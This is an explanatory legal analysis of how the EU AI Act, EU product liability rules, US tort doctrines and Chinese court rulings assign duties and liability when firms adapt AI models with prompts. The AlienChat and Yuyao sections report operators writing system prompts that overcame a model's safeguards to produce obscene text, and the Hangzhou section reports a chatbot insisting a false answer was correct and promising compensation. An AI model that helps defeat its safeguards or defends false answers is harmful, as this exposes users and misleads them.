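A firm that uses a prompted assistant to rank applicants does not yet have to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk duties. These apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026). Lawmakers postponed the original dates partly because the technical standards were late. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

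The Act's high-risk rules apply to a system already on the market before a cut-off date only if its design later changes significantly. The May draft, which predates the final amendments, gives that date as 2 August 2026. *Guidelines on how to comply with high risk AI finally published*, by the law firm Slaughter and May, notes that this exemption therefore does not cover systems launched between August 2026 and the new start date.

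It is unclear what counts as the "design" of a prompted system. A CV ranker may consist of little more than a prompt template and somebody else's model, so it would be hard to argue that rewriting most of the template leaves the design unchanged.

The guidelines are unfinished. The Commission published the draft on high-risk systems on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. It plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year, according to *EU AI Act High Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy. Separate guidelines on Article 25 are in preparation. Neither text seems to have been finalized by late November, when *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was still collecting comments on a template for a related duty. That duty requires certain deployers to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental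 rights before using it.

### Medical devices and American state laws

Medical device regulators have dealt with changing software for much longer than AI regulators have. CERRE recommends their approach as a model for the AI Act, because EU guidance on devices includes a flowchart and examples of significant and insignificant software changes. An HR department could use similar guidance to decide whether a new line in its prompt template is a significant change.

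CERRE also describes a hospital where this approach might fail. One AI system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The first system's vendor retrains it on more recent patients, as its approved plan allows, and its estimates for elderly patients improve. But the alarm system was set up for the old estimates and may now miss patients who are getting worse. Neither system has undergone a substantial modification, yet the hospital has a new risk. The same could happen to a firm that feeds a ranker's scores into a second prompt that writes the shortlist.

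In the United States, too, software becomes a medical device mainly through its intended use, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Since 2022, the law has expressly allowed the Food and Drug Administration to approve a plan for future changes, so a manufacturer can make them without a new application each time. Such a plan would suit a prompted system whose template will need regular edits.

A test based on intended use misses a general chatbot that gives a patient the same advice as an approved device if nobody sells the chatbot for that purpose. Regulators could look at the output instead, but the chatbot would then become a device when someone asked about chest pain and stop being one when they asked for a recipe. Developers could use a rule about output to identify which answers need safeguards, but regulators would have no stable product to approve.

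California's SB 53, a 2025 law about catastrophic risks, places its duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a report when they release a new model of this kind or a substantially modified version of an existing one. An HR department that writes a prompt template for such a model has no duties under the law. This is defensible because test results about the limits of a model's dangerous capabilities carry over to new prompts better than other test results do.

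Colorado's 2024 AI law used a test closer to an evaluator's. As originally enacted, it defined a substantial modification as a deliberate change that creates a new, reasonably foreseeable risk of algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed the law in 2025, before it took effect, so this definition is useful for comparison but not as a guide to current duties. Under it, changing the interface's font would not have counted, but telling a firm's ranker to prefer unbroken careers might have, because that instruction could disadvantage women who had taken time off to raise children.

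The Colorado wording depends on the risk of harm, regardless of weights or purposes. But a firm might have to test the new template to find out whether it creates such a risk, and it would have little reason to test if it didn't expect one. The word "foreseeable" eases this problem, since people can foresee the effect of a preference for unbroken careers without a test. They would be less likely to foresee that different punctuation could change the scores.

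### Do purpose tests catch people unawares?

CERRE worries that a low threshold for what counts as changing a system's purpose would turn many deployers into providers and undermine the Act's aim of matching duties to risk. An HR employee who writes a prompt has no reason to think of it as product development, since no software warns them and the assistant looks the same as before.

The objection is strong for summaries and agents, where even lawyers can't say with confidence which uses count, but weaker for the CV ranker. The HR department may know nothing about the model's weights or training, but it knows that it is ranking job applicants. The adapting party is better placed to notice the purpose than any other fact that a law could use as a trigger. The size of the consequence will surprise it, since the same page of instructions can bring a conformity assessment and ten years of record-keeping.

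A higher threshold would spare such firms the surprise, but it would also exempt rankers used to reject people. A better option would be to keep the purpose test and make the duties easier to discover and meet. A developer could have its assistant display a notice when someone saves a prompt that mentions applicants and scores. Regulators could publish a short standard assessment for firms that use a ranker only on their own vacancies.

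## Who is liable when a prompted system causes harm?

The AI Act imposes duties meant to prevent harm, and liability law decides who pays if harm occurs. Under the EU's new liability rules, a company that sells a prompted system under its own name is liable if a defect in it injures someone, even if the company was careful. The developer of the base model may be liable too. In the United States, liability depends mostly on older doctrines about components and altered products. Chinese courts have imprisoned people who prompted models to produce illegal material, and have cleared the operator of a general chatbot that gave a false answer.

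The EU rules don't cover most of the harm the CV ranker could do, so suppose instead that a vendor writes a system prompt that turns a general chat assistant into a medicines adviser, and sells the adviser to a pharmacy chain. A customer asks it about a painkiller, takes twice the safe dose on its advice and ends up in hospital. She could try to sue the assistant's developer, the vendor or the pharmacy chain.

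### Software as a product

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. She doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless.

The EU's new product liability rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. The European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, gives the date as 9 December, but the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) explains that a correction has since moved it by a day. Earlier products stay under the 1985 law, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product.

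The Directive ends that disagreement by treating software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud. The recitals expressly include AI systems. Information is not a product, and neither is "the mere source code of software". Someone who sells a document of 50 useful prompts is therefore probably selling information, like the publisher of an e-book. The vendor of the medicines adviser is selling software, because its customers get a working system.

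The types of damage covered limit the reach of these rules more than the definition of a product does. Claimants can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss of data they don't use professionally. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses don't trigger liability by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people but not for money the agent loses.

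An applicant whom a CV ranker wrongly rejects has usually lost the chance of a salary and may have suffered discrimination, but neither harm is enough for a claim under the Directive. The Directive also judges a product by the safety the public is entitled to expect, not by its fitness for use, so a ranker isn't defective merely because it puts the wrong accountant first. The applicant has to rely on other laws, such as those against discrimination.

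### Developer, vendor and pharmacy

The vendor of the medicines adviser is the easiest party to hold liable. It counts as a manufacturer because it developed the product and put its name on it, either of which would be enough. The Directive also treats providers under the AI Act as manufacturers, so a firm that becomes the provider of a high-risk system by prompting a general one could take on this liability as well as its regulatory duties.

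The pharmacy chain would count as a manufacturer if it offered the adviser under its own brand, even if it had never seen the system prompt. If it offered the adviser under the vendor's name, it would probably be a distributor. A distributor is liable only if nobody can identify a responsible company in the EU and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of the injured person's request.

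The developer is liable if the base model was a defective component that made the adviser defective. A component can be intangible, so a model can count as one. If both companies are liable, the customer can claim the full amount from either, and the one that pays can try to recover a share from the other under national law. Neither company can use its terms of service to limit its liability to her.

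The developer has a defence if it can prove that the defect is attributable to the adviser's design, or to instructions that the vendor gave the developer. A system prompt does not fit the second ground well, because it goes to the model and not to the developer. The developer would do better to argue that the prompt is part of the adviser's design.

Tests could help decide this. Suppose experts put the customer's question to the model a hundred times with the vendor's prompt and a hundred times without it. If the model gives the dangerous dose 30 times with the prompt and once without, the prompt appears to be the cause. If it gives the dangerous dose 30 times in both conditions, the developer's defence is much weaker. Liability is harder to assign if the model gives the wrong dose equally often in both conditions, but always adds a warning to check the packet when used without the prompt.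 The developer could then blame the vendor's prompt for asking for short answers without warnings, and the vendor could blame the developer's model for the wrong dose.

A vendor that builds its adviser on an open model is liable for defects in the model, and may be the only party that is. The rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so people who give a model away on those terms are not liable.

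### Is a new prompt a substantial modification?

The Directive also treats a person as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it or put it into service. This rule matters more for a customer who changes an existing product than for the vendor, which made its own. For example, the vendor may have tested its adviser for adults, and the pharmacy chain may then add a line to the system prompt telling it to answer questions about children's doses.

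A modification is substantial if product safety law classes it as substantial. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must meet two conditions:

1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type, and the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee this.
2. It changes the nature of the hazard, creates a new hazard or increases the risk.

The pharmacy's extra line plausibly meets both conditions. Advising parents is a purpose the vendor had not assessed, and an overdose that an adult would survive can kill a small child. The definition doesn't require a change to code or weights, so one sentence of English could be enough. An instruction to be more cheerful probably wouldn't meet either, unless it led the adviser to play down side effects.

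A recital describes the test more loosely. It treats a modification as substantial if it changes the intended functions, affects compliance with safety requirements, or changes the risk profile, and any one of these is enough. Under that wording, a prompt that made the adviser more dangerous without changing its purpose would more easily count as substantial. Recitals help courts interpret EU laws but can't override the articles, so the stricter wording should prevail.

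As under the AI Act, much depends on the wording of the original assessment. Even if a developer wrote that customers would adapt its assistant to every lawful purpose, a court might require some evidence that the developer had considered medical advice before accepting that it foresaw the assistant being turned into a medicines adviser.

The most awkward requirement for prompts is that the change be outside the manufacturer's control. The Directive gives two signs of control: that the manufacturer carried out, authorised or consented to the modification, and that it can still supply software updates. A company that runs its model or application on its own servers can nearly always supply updates.

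The second sign is more sensibly read as requiring the manufacturer to control the particular change. Read literally, it would mean that a hosted product never leaves its maker's control, so no customer's prompt could be a modification outside that control. The pharmacy would then escape this rule even if it had ignored the vendor's warnings about children. The rules on consent give the first reading some support, because a manufacturer doesn't consent to someone connecting another component merely by making it technically possible or failing to prohibit it. By analogy, a vendor that provides a text box for extra instructions would not be consenting to everything customers type into it. A vendor that advertised the box for adding new groups of patients would be in a weaker position.

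If the pharmacy does count as a manufacturer, it can escape liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product that its modification did not affect. This defence is easy to apply when a company fits new seats in a van and the brakes turn out to be faulty. It is harder to apply to a prompt, whose effects can't be as clearly separated from the rest of the system because the model uses the prompt to produce every answer. The pharmacy could try to show that the adviser made the same mistake before the new line was added, but it would need to have kept the old version, or at least records of its answers.

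A substantially modified product counts as new, so the ten-year period for bringing claims starts again. It seems to follow that an adviser launched in 2025 could come under the new rules if someone substantially rewrites its prompt in 2027.

Liability for internal use is less clear. The Austrian developer and blogger Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, thinks a tax adviser who drafts client letters with ChatGPT does not become a manufacturer, although she remains liable for mistakes in the letters under existing rules. That seems right for ordinary use, but the Directive also counts anyone who develops a product for their own use as a manufacturer, and it covers products that are first used in a business and never sold. A pharmacy chain that built its own AI adviser to answer customers would therefore find it hard to argue that it was only a user.

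### What an untested prompt does to a defence

A company can avoid liability under the Directive by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge at the time. A vendor that never tested its adviser on painkillers therefore cannot rely on its own ignorance if an afternoon of testing would have revealed the dangerous answer. Reed Smith notes that Finland will continue to exclude this defence.

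Once a claimant has shown that her claim is plausible, a court can also order the company to disclose relevant evidence. For the medicines adviser, this would presumably include the system prompt, the model version and the test results. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut that presumption.

A court must also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. She doesn't have to explain how the model works or why that makes her case difficult. This matters for prompted systems because even the companies may not know why one wording produced a dangerous answer and another didn't.

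An on-screen warning won't necessarily protect the vendor from liability. Warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe, and foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as by inattentive users. A vendor that sells advice about medicines, for example, should expect people in pain to skim it.

The developer can also be liable for a change it makes later. Manufacturers can normally escape liability for defects that arose after they sold a product, but not if the defect comes from software within their control, including updates. If the developer replaces the base model and the adviser starts giving dangerous answers under the same prompt, the developer can't escape liability by showing that the old model was safe.

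### National laws

An EU directive requires member states to pass their own laws to implement it. Reed Smith reviewed their progress less than four months before the 9 December 2026 deadline. Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, twelve countries had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five (Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain) had made no publicly known progress.

Germany's parliament passed a new law on 8 October and published it on 27 October, according to Januschewsky. In Austria, consultation on a draft closed on 12 November, but the government had not put a bill before parliament by 4 December.

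These delays matter because a directive generally can't impose duties on a private company until a national law implements it. In a country that hasn't yet passed such a law, the injured customer would have to sue under the old law. The courts should interpret that law in line with the new rules as far as its wording allows. She might also have a claim against the state.

In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability for harms outside product liability, but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a debate in October 2026 in which Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member argued that the AI Act was enough. The rejected job applicant currently depends on national law and the EU's existing rules against discrimination.

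### American doctrines on components and altered products

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, so the same facts can lead to different results in different states. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of that law by the American Law Institute, a component's seller is liable in two situations. In the first, the component was itself defective and caused the harm. In the second, the seller substantially participated in integrating the component into the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and that defect caused the harm.

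A company is therefore not liable merely for selling a sound component to somebody who misuses it. A developer that gives every customer the same model and the same general documentation could argue that it took no part in designing the medicines adviser. That argument would be harder to make if the developer's engineers had helped the vendor write the prompt.

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal court in Florida applied this doctrine to a language model in May 2025. A mother had sued the company behind Character.AI, a service on which people talk to chatbot characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. She also sued Google, alleging that it had contributed to the underlying technology. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. The judge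 also allowed the claim against Google as a component maker to proceed.

The court was deciding whether the case could continue, so it assumed that the mother's allegations were true. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, and no jury decided whether the app was defective or how involved Google was. The ruling shows that a court can let claims proceed against both the company that runs a chatbot and a company further up the supply chain. Users of Character.AI create many of its characters by writing descriptions, so the case is fairly close to prompt-based repurposing, but the court didn't divide responsibility between the author of a character and the company.

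The other doctrine concerns products altered after sale. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court held that the manufacturer was not liable for the design, because the employer had substantially altered a machine that was safe when sold. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), which involved a meat grinder without its safety guard, the same court added that a manufacturer may still have to warn people about the dangers of foreseeable alterations.

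A developer would like to compare the vendor's prompt to the hole in the moulding machine's gate, and the comparison is good if the prompt disables a safeguard that the developer built in and told customers to keep. It is weaker if the vendor only tells the model to answer questions about medicines, because developers sell models for customers to instruct. Many states also hold manufacturers liable for some kinds of foreseeable misuse, and a developer can easily foresee that somebody will ask a general assistant about painkillers. The machine's manufacturer also could not repair the gate remotely, whereas a developer that hosts its model can often refuse a request or cut off a customer.

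### Negligence and the cost of a test

If a court decides that a chatbot is a service, or that the claim is about its words, the claimant may have to prove negligence. She must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her harm. A well-known formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) treats a missing precaution as careless if

B < P × L,

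where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L the size of that harm. Suppose a set of tests on common painkillers costs the vendor $20,000 and would remove a 1% chance of injuries worth $5 million. The expected saving is $50,000, so the vendor should have run the tests. If the tests would have caught only a third of the dangerous answers, the saving falls to about $16,700 and the formula no longer requires them. (The figures are invented, and courts rarely have numbers this clear.)

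The same formula would give different results for the developer and the vendor. Relevant tests cost the vendor less because it knows what people will ask, but one improvement to the developer's model could prevent injuries in thousands of products.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a Georgia court rejected a radio host's claim against the developer of ChatGPT in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. The claim failed partly because OpenAI had warned users about such errors and the host hadn't shown that the company was negligent. The journalist had also realised that the story was false and never published it. A patient who follows a medicines adviser is in a different position, because the vendor sells the advice for people to rely on.

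For the CV ranker, *Mobley v. Workday* is more useful than any of these cases, although it concerns discrimination rather than tort. Derek Mobley applied unsuccessfully for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's recruiting software. In 2024, a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by screening applicants for them. In May 2025, the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age discrimination claim. Neither ruling found that the software discriminates, but the first means that a vendor can't assume only the employer can be sued.

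### AlienChat: who made the conversations?

AlienChat was a Chinese companion app whose operators connected it to a foreign language model. They launched it in June 2023, and it eventually had about 116,000 registered users, about 24,000 of whom paid. Police arrested the two defendants in April 2024 after a user's complaint. In September 2025, a district court in Shanghai convicted them of making obscene material for profit and sentenced one to four years in prison and the other to 18 months.

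The *Yangtse Evening Post* reported that the evidence included a sample of 12,495 chats by 150 paying users. Police experts classed 3,618 of the chats (29%) as obscene, and 141 of the 150 users had at least one such chat.

Users asked for the text, the model wrote it, and the defendants supplied the app and its system prompts. The lawyers and judges disagreed about what kind of act this was. The *Beijing News* traces how the offence changed for one defendant.

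| Stage | Offence |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegal use of information networks |
| Police detain the defendant | Making obscene material |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Making and disseminating obscene material; illegal use of networks |
| Police hand the case to prosecutors | Making obscene material; illegal use of networks |
| Prosecutors bring charges | Disseminating obscene material |
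| District court, September 2025 | Making obscene material |
| Appeal court, 3 December 2026 | Making and disseminating obscene material |

The district court chose "making" largely because the defendants had written and revised system prompts that overcame the model's restrictions and allowed it to produce obscene text continuously. By this reasoning, someone can make a text without writing or even reading it if they set up the system that produces it.

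Both defendants appealed. The Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court heard the case on 14 January 2026 and adjourned. A defence lawyer told the *Beijing News* that the judges wanted to consider whether an expert should explain the technology. After a second hearing on 21 May, the court ruled on 3 December. It added "disseminating" to the offence and left both sentences unchanged. Chinese law covers both acts in the same article with the same range of penalties, so the change didn't require a different sentence.

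The court's reasons for adding "disseminating" are not yet public. It may have added the word because the app delivered the text to many paying users, although each user received only their own conversation. A court that calls this dissemination is treating the operator as both a maker and a distributor.

### Yuyao: users inside somebody else's framework

Six people in China built a paid service on an existing model, and it produced sexual chats and more than 370,000 images. A court in Yuyao, in the east of the country, convicted all six of making obscene material for profit and gave them sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, *Legal Daily* reported in November 2026. None of them appealed.

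The defendants pointed out that users had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court answered that users could act only within a technical framework the defendants had built. It found that the defendants had substantive control over the output and that their conduct directly caused the obscene content.

The judge who handled the case explained that a general model comes with safeguards and isn't in itself a tool for crime. In her view, the defendants had turned a general-purpose tool into one dedicated to producing obscene material. Her reasoning resembles the argument that a prompted system can have its own purpose while the base model keeps its original one. In this case, the practical effect is to distinguish the people who adapted the model from the company that made it.

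The judge also suggested limits on punishment. She thought courts should distinguish bulk generation from generation on request, and public distribution from private exchanges. In her view, they should partly discount very large numbers of images, because AI can produce thousands with little effort.

Users can still be responsible for what they do with the output. In March 2026, a Beijing court ordered a user to apologise and pay compensation for AI-generated videos containing false claims about a dead livestreaming host (China Daily, *Court holds users liable for generated content online*, 2026). The user had published the videos without checking them. The question in the Yuyao case was who had made the material.

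### Hangzhou: a false answer from a general chatbot

In a civil case, the Hangzhou Internet Court found the operator of a general chatbot not liable. A user had asked about university admissions and received false information about a campus. When he objected, the chatbot's replies repeated that the information was correct, offered him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan.

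The court decided that the offer didn't bind the company. It also held that generative AI is a service, not a product, so the user had to prove fault (two lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, 2026). One of its reasons was that generative AI has no stable, standardised quality to inspect. EU lawmakers instead classed software as a product and didn't require injured people to prove fault, partly because software's complexity makes fault and defects hard to prove.

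The operator had warned users clearly about errors and used standard methods to improve accuracy, so the court found no fault. The user hadn't shown any actual loss either. Neither side appealed. (The lawyers date the ruling to December 2025, while Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling WLG, dates it to January 2026.)

The court's standard of care depends on how the system is used. A general assistant has to reach the average technical level of the market, but a service for health care, counselling or emotional companionship has to meet stricter technical requirements and give its users special protection. If a company prompts a general assistant to act as a companion, the duty of care may rise even though the model's weights stay the same. In this case, the same company had trained the model and run the chatbot, so the court didn't have to decide who would owe the stricter duty if different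 companies had done so.

### When an honest adaptation fails

The results in Yuyao and Hangzhou are easy to reconcile because the defendants in Yuyao wanted the illegal output, while the chatbot's operator in Hangzhou had tried to prevent false answers. The vendor of the medicines adviser falls between them. Like the defendants in Yuyao, it chose a dangerous subject and wrote the instructions, but it wanted correct answers.

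It is unclear whether such a vendor has "substantive control" over what the adviser tells people. The vendor can change the prompt, restrict the topics or switch the system off. But Liang, Lin and colleagues found in interviews that even experienced prompt developers struggle to predict what a model will do. In Yuyao, the court could infer control because the service reliably produced what its makers intended. A court could not draw the same inference from a single dangerous dose among thousands of correct ones.

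The criminal cases also leave the original developer's liability open, because neither court was trying the company that made the base model. The courts convicted the people who overcame its safeguards, but did not decide whether those safeguards were good enough, or whether a developer would have to pay if an honest customer's prompt weakened them by accident. Under EU law, the injured customer can sue the vendor without proving fault, whatever anyone intended. But the vendor may then claim part of the money back from the developer, and a court would have to decide how much the prompt and the model each contributed to the dangerous answer.

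## How should liability be divided between developer and adapting party?

Even if experts can show how much the adapting party's prompt and the developer's model each contributed to a dangerous answer, the court still needs a reason to make one company pay more than the other. Recent work on AI liability suggests considering each company's control, knowledge and profit, whether it could have foreseen the harm, and how much preventing it would have cost. For prompted systems, these factors mostly support making the adapting party pay for failures specific to its use and the developer pay for flaws that affect every use of the model.

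### Grounds for making a company pay

The most common approach is to divide liability according to who controls the harmful feature. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, argue that each company should do whatever is possible, reasonable and appropriate to prevent harm, given its control over the system. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) divides a system into layers and assigns responsibility for a failure in any layer to whoever controls that layer. The vendor of the medicines adviser controls the prompt's request for short answers without warnings, while the developer controls what the model learned about painkillers.

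Zhang (2026), in *Liability for Third-Party Fine-Tuning*, also bases liability on control, and argues that fine-tuning restructures a model's behaviour instead of invoking abilities it already has. Prompting mostly invokes existing abilities, but that alone doesn't make the vendor's liability small, because the vendor decided to leave out a warning, even though doing so required no new ability.

It is less clear how to divide liability by knowledge, because each company knows something the other doesn't. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) observes that users best understand how they will use a system but may not know about limitations that others found further up the supply chain. The Future of Life Institute (2023) argued that providers should bear more liability where they know more, for instance about how they tested the system.

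*AI Liability Along the Value Chain* (2025) adapts the law on component suppliers to AI and treats foreseeability as relevant to liability. A developer can foresee that somebody will build a medicines adviser, but not that a particular vendor's prompt will remove the warnings. The vendor can foresee more because it has only one use to consider.

*Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025) proposed to the European Parliament that a single operator should pay for harm from a high-risk system, regardless of fault. That operator would be whoever controls the system and benefits economically from its use. Economic benefit alone would be a poor basis for liability if the aim is to prevent harm, because the developer would pay part of every loss, including losses it could not have prevented.

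Economists usually decide who should be liable by comparing the costs of preventing harm. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) adopts an idea from Steven Shavell's work on accident law, that the party able to reduce harm most cheaply should be liable. It adds that if several parties can each reduce the harm, exempting one from liability encourages that party to do too little.

### Two hundred uses of one model

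Suppose 200 firms each prompt the same model for a different use, and each use carries an expected loss of €20,000. (The figures are invented.) Of this, €15,000 comes from failures specific to the use, which the firm could remove with a test costing €8,000. The other €5,000 comes from a flaw in the model that affects all 200 uses. The developer can fix it once for €500,000, which would prevent €1 million in expected losses.

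The table assumes that each company takes a precaution only if doing so costs the company less than the liability it would avoid. It also assumes that the developer knows too little about the 200 uses to test them itself at a reasonable cost.

| Who pays for the losses | Precautions taken | Cost of precautions | Remaining losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither company | None | €0 | €4 million | €4 million |
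| Developer alone | The developer mends the flaw | €0.5 million | €3 million | €3.5 million |
| Adapting parties alone | Each firm tests its own use | €1.6 million | €1 million | €2.6 million |
| Each company for the losses it can prevent | Both | €2.1 million | €0 | €2.1 million |

If the adapting parties bear all the liability, no single firm will spend €500,000 to avoid a €5,000 loss. The 200 firms could contribute €2,500 each, but each would gain by letting the others pay. If the flaw comes from training, they also can't repair it with their own prompts. Germani and Spitale point out, for example, that no prompt can fully compensate for biased training data.

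Splitting every loss by a fixed percentage doesn't work either. If the adapting party pays a share s of each loss, it tests only if s × €15,000 is more than €8,000, so s must exceed 53%. The developer fixes the flaw only if (1 − s) × €1 million is more than €500,000, so s must be below 50%. No percentage satisfies both conditions, so in this example liability has to follow the cause of each loss.

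A rule based on fault can achieve the same result, because a company that skips a worthwhile precaution pays for the harm that the precaution would have prevented. A report by the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila (Mozilla, 2025) proposes a similar rule, under which companies along the chain would share liability if claimants could show fault. Claimants would get easier rules of proof and better access to evidence, and courts would apply stricter liability in some cases.

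The calculation assumes that victims claim. If only half of them do, a firm's expected liability for use-specific failures falls to €7,500, and the €8,000 test no longer saves it money. Bertolini also finds no evidence that product liability has made companies invest more in safety beforehand, and credits safety legislation and reputation more. The example can therefore show which rule gives companies the right incentives, but not how strongly companies would respond to them.

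The result also depends on who can test cheaply. If the developer could use its own models to test each use for €1,000, making the developer alone liable would cost only €700,000 in total. That would be a strong argument for developer liability, although the developer would still need to learn from each firm what counts as a failure.

### If the adapting party cannot pay

Suppose the €15,000 represents a 1% chance of a €1.5 million injury, and the vendor has only €200,000 in assets. It can't lose more than that, so its expected liability is €2,000, and it has no financial reason to pay €8,000 for the test. Only a vendor with more than €800,000 in assets would. If the injury happens, the victim recovers at most €200,000.

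*Governing AI Agents* (2025) suggests considering each company's resources to remedy harm as well as its ability to prevent it. If the developer had to pay whatever the vendor couldn't, its expected cost for this customer would be €13,000, so it would have a reason to demand a test result or proof of insurance before serving the vendor. The law could instead require vendors to buy insurance, and insurers would charge much more to cover an untested adviser.

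Either solution could exclude small firms that would have done no harm. But a lower standard for them would leave an injured customer worse off for having bought from a small company. Hacker and Holweg would simplify small firms' paperwork and leave their liability unchanged.

### If the adapting party cannot examine the model

A vendor that uses a hosted model can test the model's answers but can't inspect its training or repair it. That is a good reason not to hold the vendor liable for the shared flaw. The vendor has less excuse for failures that a simple test would have revealed, such as asking the adviser about painkillers.

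Testing can also cost a vendor more when it lacks information about the model. If each firm had to discover the model's weaknesses for itself, a test might cost €16,000 instead of €8,000. None of the 200 firms would then run it, and €3 million of preventable losses would remain. The developer could prevent this by sharing what it already knows.

The victim's problem is harder, because somebody has to work out whether the prompt or the model caused the loss. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists this difficulty among the reasons to doubt that existing liability rules suit general-purpose AI. Hacker and Holweg would compare the original model with the customised one, much like testing the medicines adviser with and without its prompt. They would generally hold the developer liable only if the original produces the harmful output often enough to be statistically significant.

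This comparison is harder for a prompt than for fine-tuning, because a model doesn't rank applicants until somebody asks it to. The experts would need a plain reference prompt, such as "Rank these applicants for this job", and the companies would argue over its wording. Suppose they agree on one, and the model wrongly rejects 2% of applicants with it and 5% with the vendor's template. A court could then attribute two-fifths of the errors to the developer and three-fifths to the vendor. Even that split would favor the vendor, since no model ranks perfectly and the vendor chose to use this one.

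The experts also need the original model, which the developer may have retired. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository where developers deposit unmodified versions. A new law could then presume that a developer that deposited nothing was responsible. The developer could rebut that presumption with documentation, or by showing evidence to a neutral third party in confidence.

### Duties upstream and downstream

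In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) consider what regulators could require of the developer and the adapting party. They note that official guidance could also influence what courts regard as reasonable care.

| Subject | Possible duty of the adapting party | Possible duty of the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Test the modified model | Test whether likely modifications would increase risk |
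| Safeguards | Add new ones if it has altered the old ones | Leave a safety margin for likely modifications |
| Information | Update the documentation and report incidents | Explain the model's capabilities and limitations |
| Supervision | Register with an authority | Vet customers, monitor and restrict modifications, and withdraw access |

They have reservations about placing duties on either party. Adapting parties are numerous, often small, and may lack the access they need to find and reduce risks. Developers can't predict every change to their models, and might respond to new duties by forbidding useful changes or monitoring customers too closely. If only developers had duties, a regulator might be unable to act directly against an adapting party that made a model dangerous. A third option is to clarify how liability law applies or issue voluntary guidance, without adding duties.

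Williams and colleagues recommend starting with voluntary guidance for both developers and adapting parties. If developers are later regulated, they should have to consider how others might modify their models. Duties for adapting parties should follow if serious risks remain. These duties might apply to those who knowingly weaken a regulated model's safeguards, or who have other reasons to think they have made it unacceptably risky. Those parties would have to register and show either that the risk was acceptable or that they had reduced it.

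It is unclear how much of this would apply to the CV ranker. The paper excludes organisations that use a model as it is for a specific purpose, but it lists prompting among the ways to modify a model. A template that overrides the model's refusals would fit the proposal better than one used to get a score from 0 to 9.

### Mainly upstream, mainly downstream or jointly?

Hacker and Holweg give the best argument for placing duties on the developer: one developer can deal with a risk at its source more cheaply than a thousand firms can downstream. This is persuasive for shared flaws, but *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) points out that some risks arise only when someone combines a model with particular tools and a particular setting. A developer liable for all of these risks would probably raise its prices or ban whole categories of use, and careless vendors would have less reason to improve.

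One reason to hold the adapting party liable is that it chose the use and wrote the instructions. But downstream liability can let the developer do less to make the model safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows this with a formal model in which a developer first makes a technology safe to some degree and an adapting party can then make it safer. The two share the revenue, which grows with safety.

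An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Each unit of safety brings in 4, which the two companies share equally, and a company that adds x units pays x². Without regulation, each adds 1 unit, so safety is 2 and each company earns 2 × 2 − 1 = 3. Suppose a regulator then requires the adapting party to bring total safety to at least 1.8. The developer can choose to add nothing, because the adapting party must make up the difference. The developer's profit rises to 3.6, the adapting party's falls to 0.36, and safety falls from 2 to 1.8. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both sides can avoid this. They model minimum standards rather than liability, but a liability rule that applied only to adapting parties could have a similar effect.

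Joint liability protects the victim best. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) describes how product liability law can hold everyone in the chain of sale liable and let them sort out who finally pays. A developer responsible for 5% of a loss may then have to pay all of it if the vendor is bankrupt. That is hard on the developer, but otherwise the injured customer, who is responsible for none of the loss, would bear the vendor's share.

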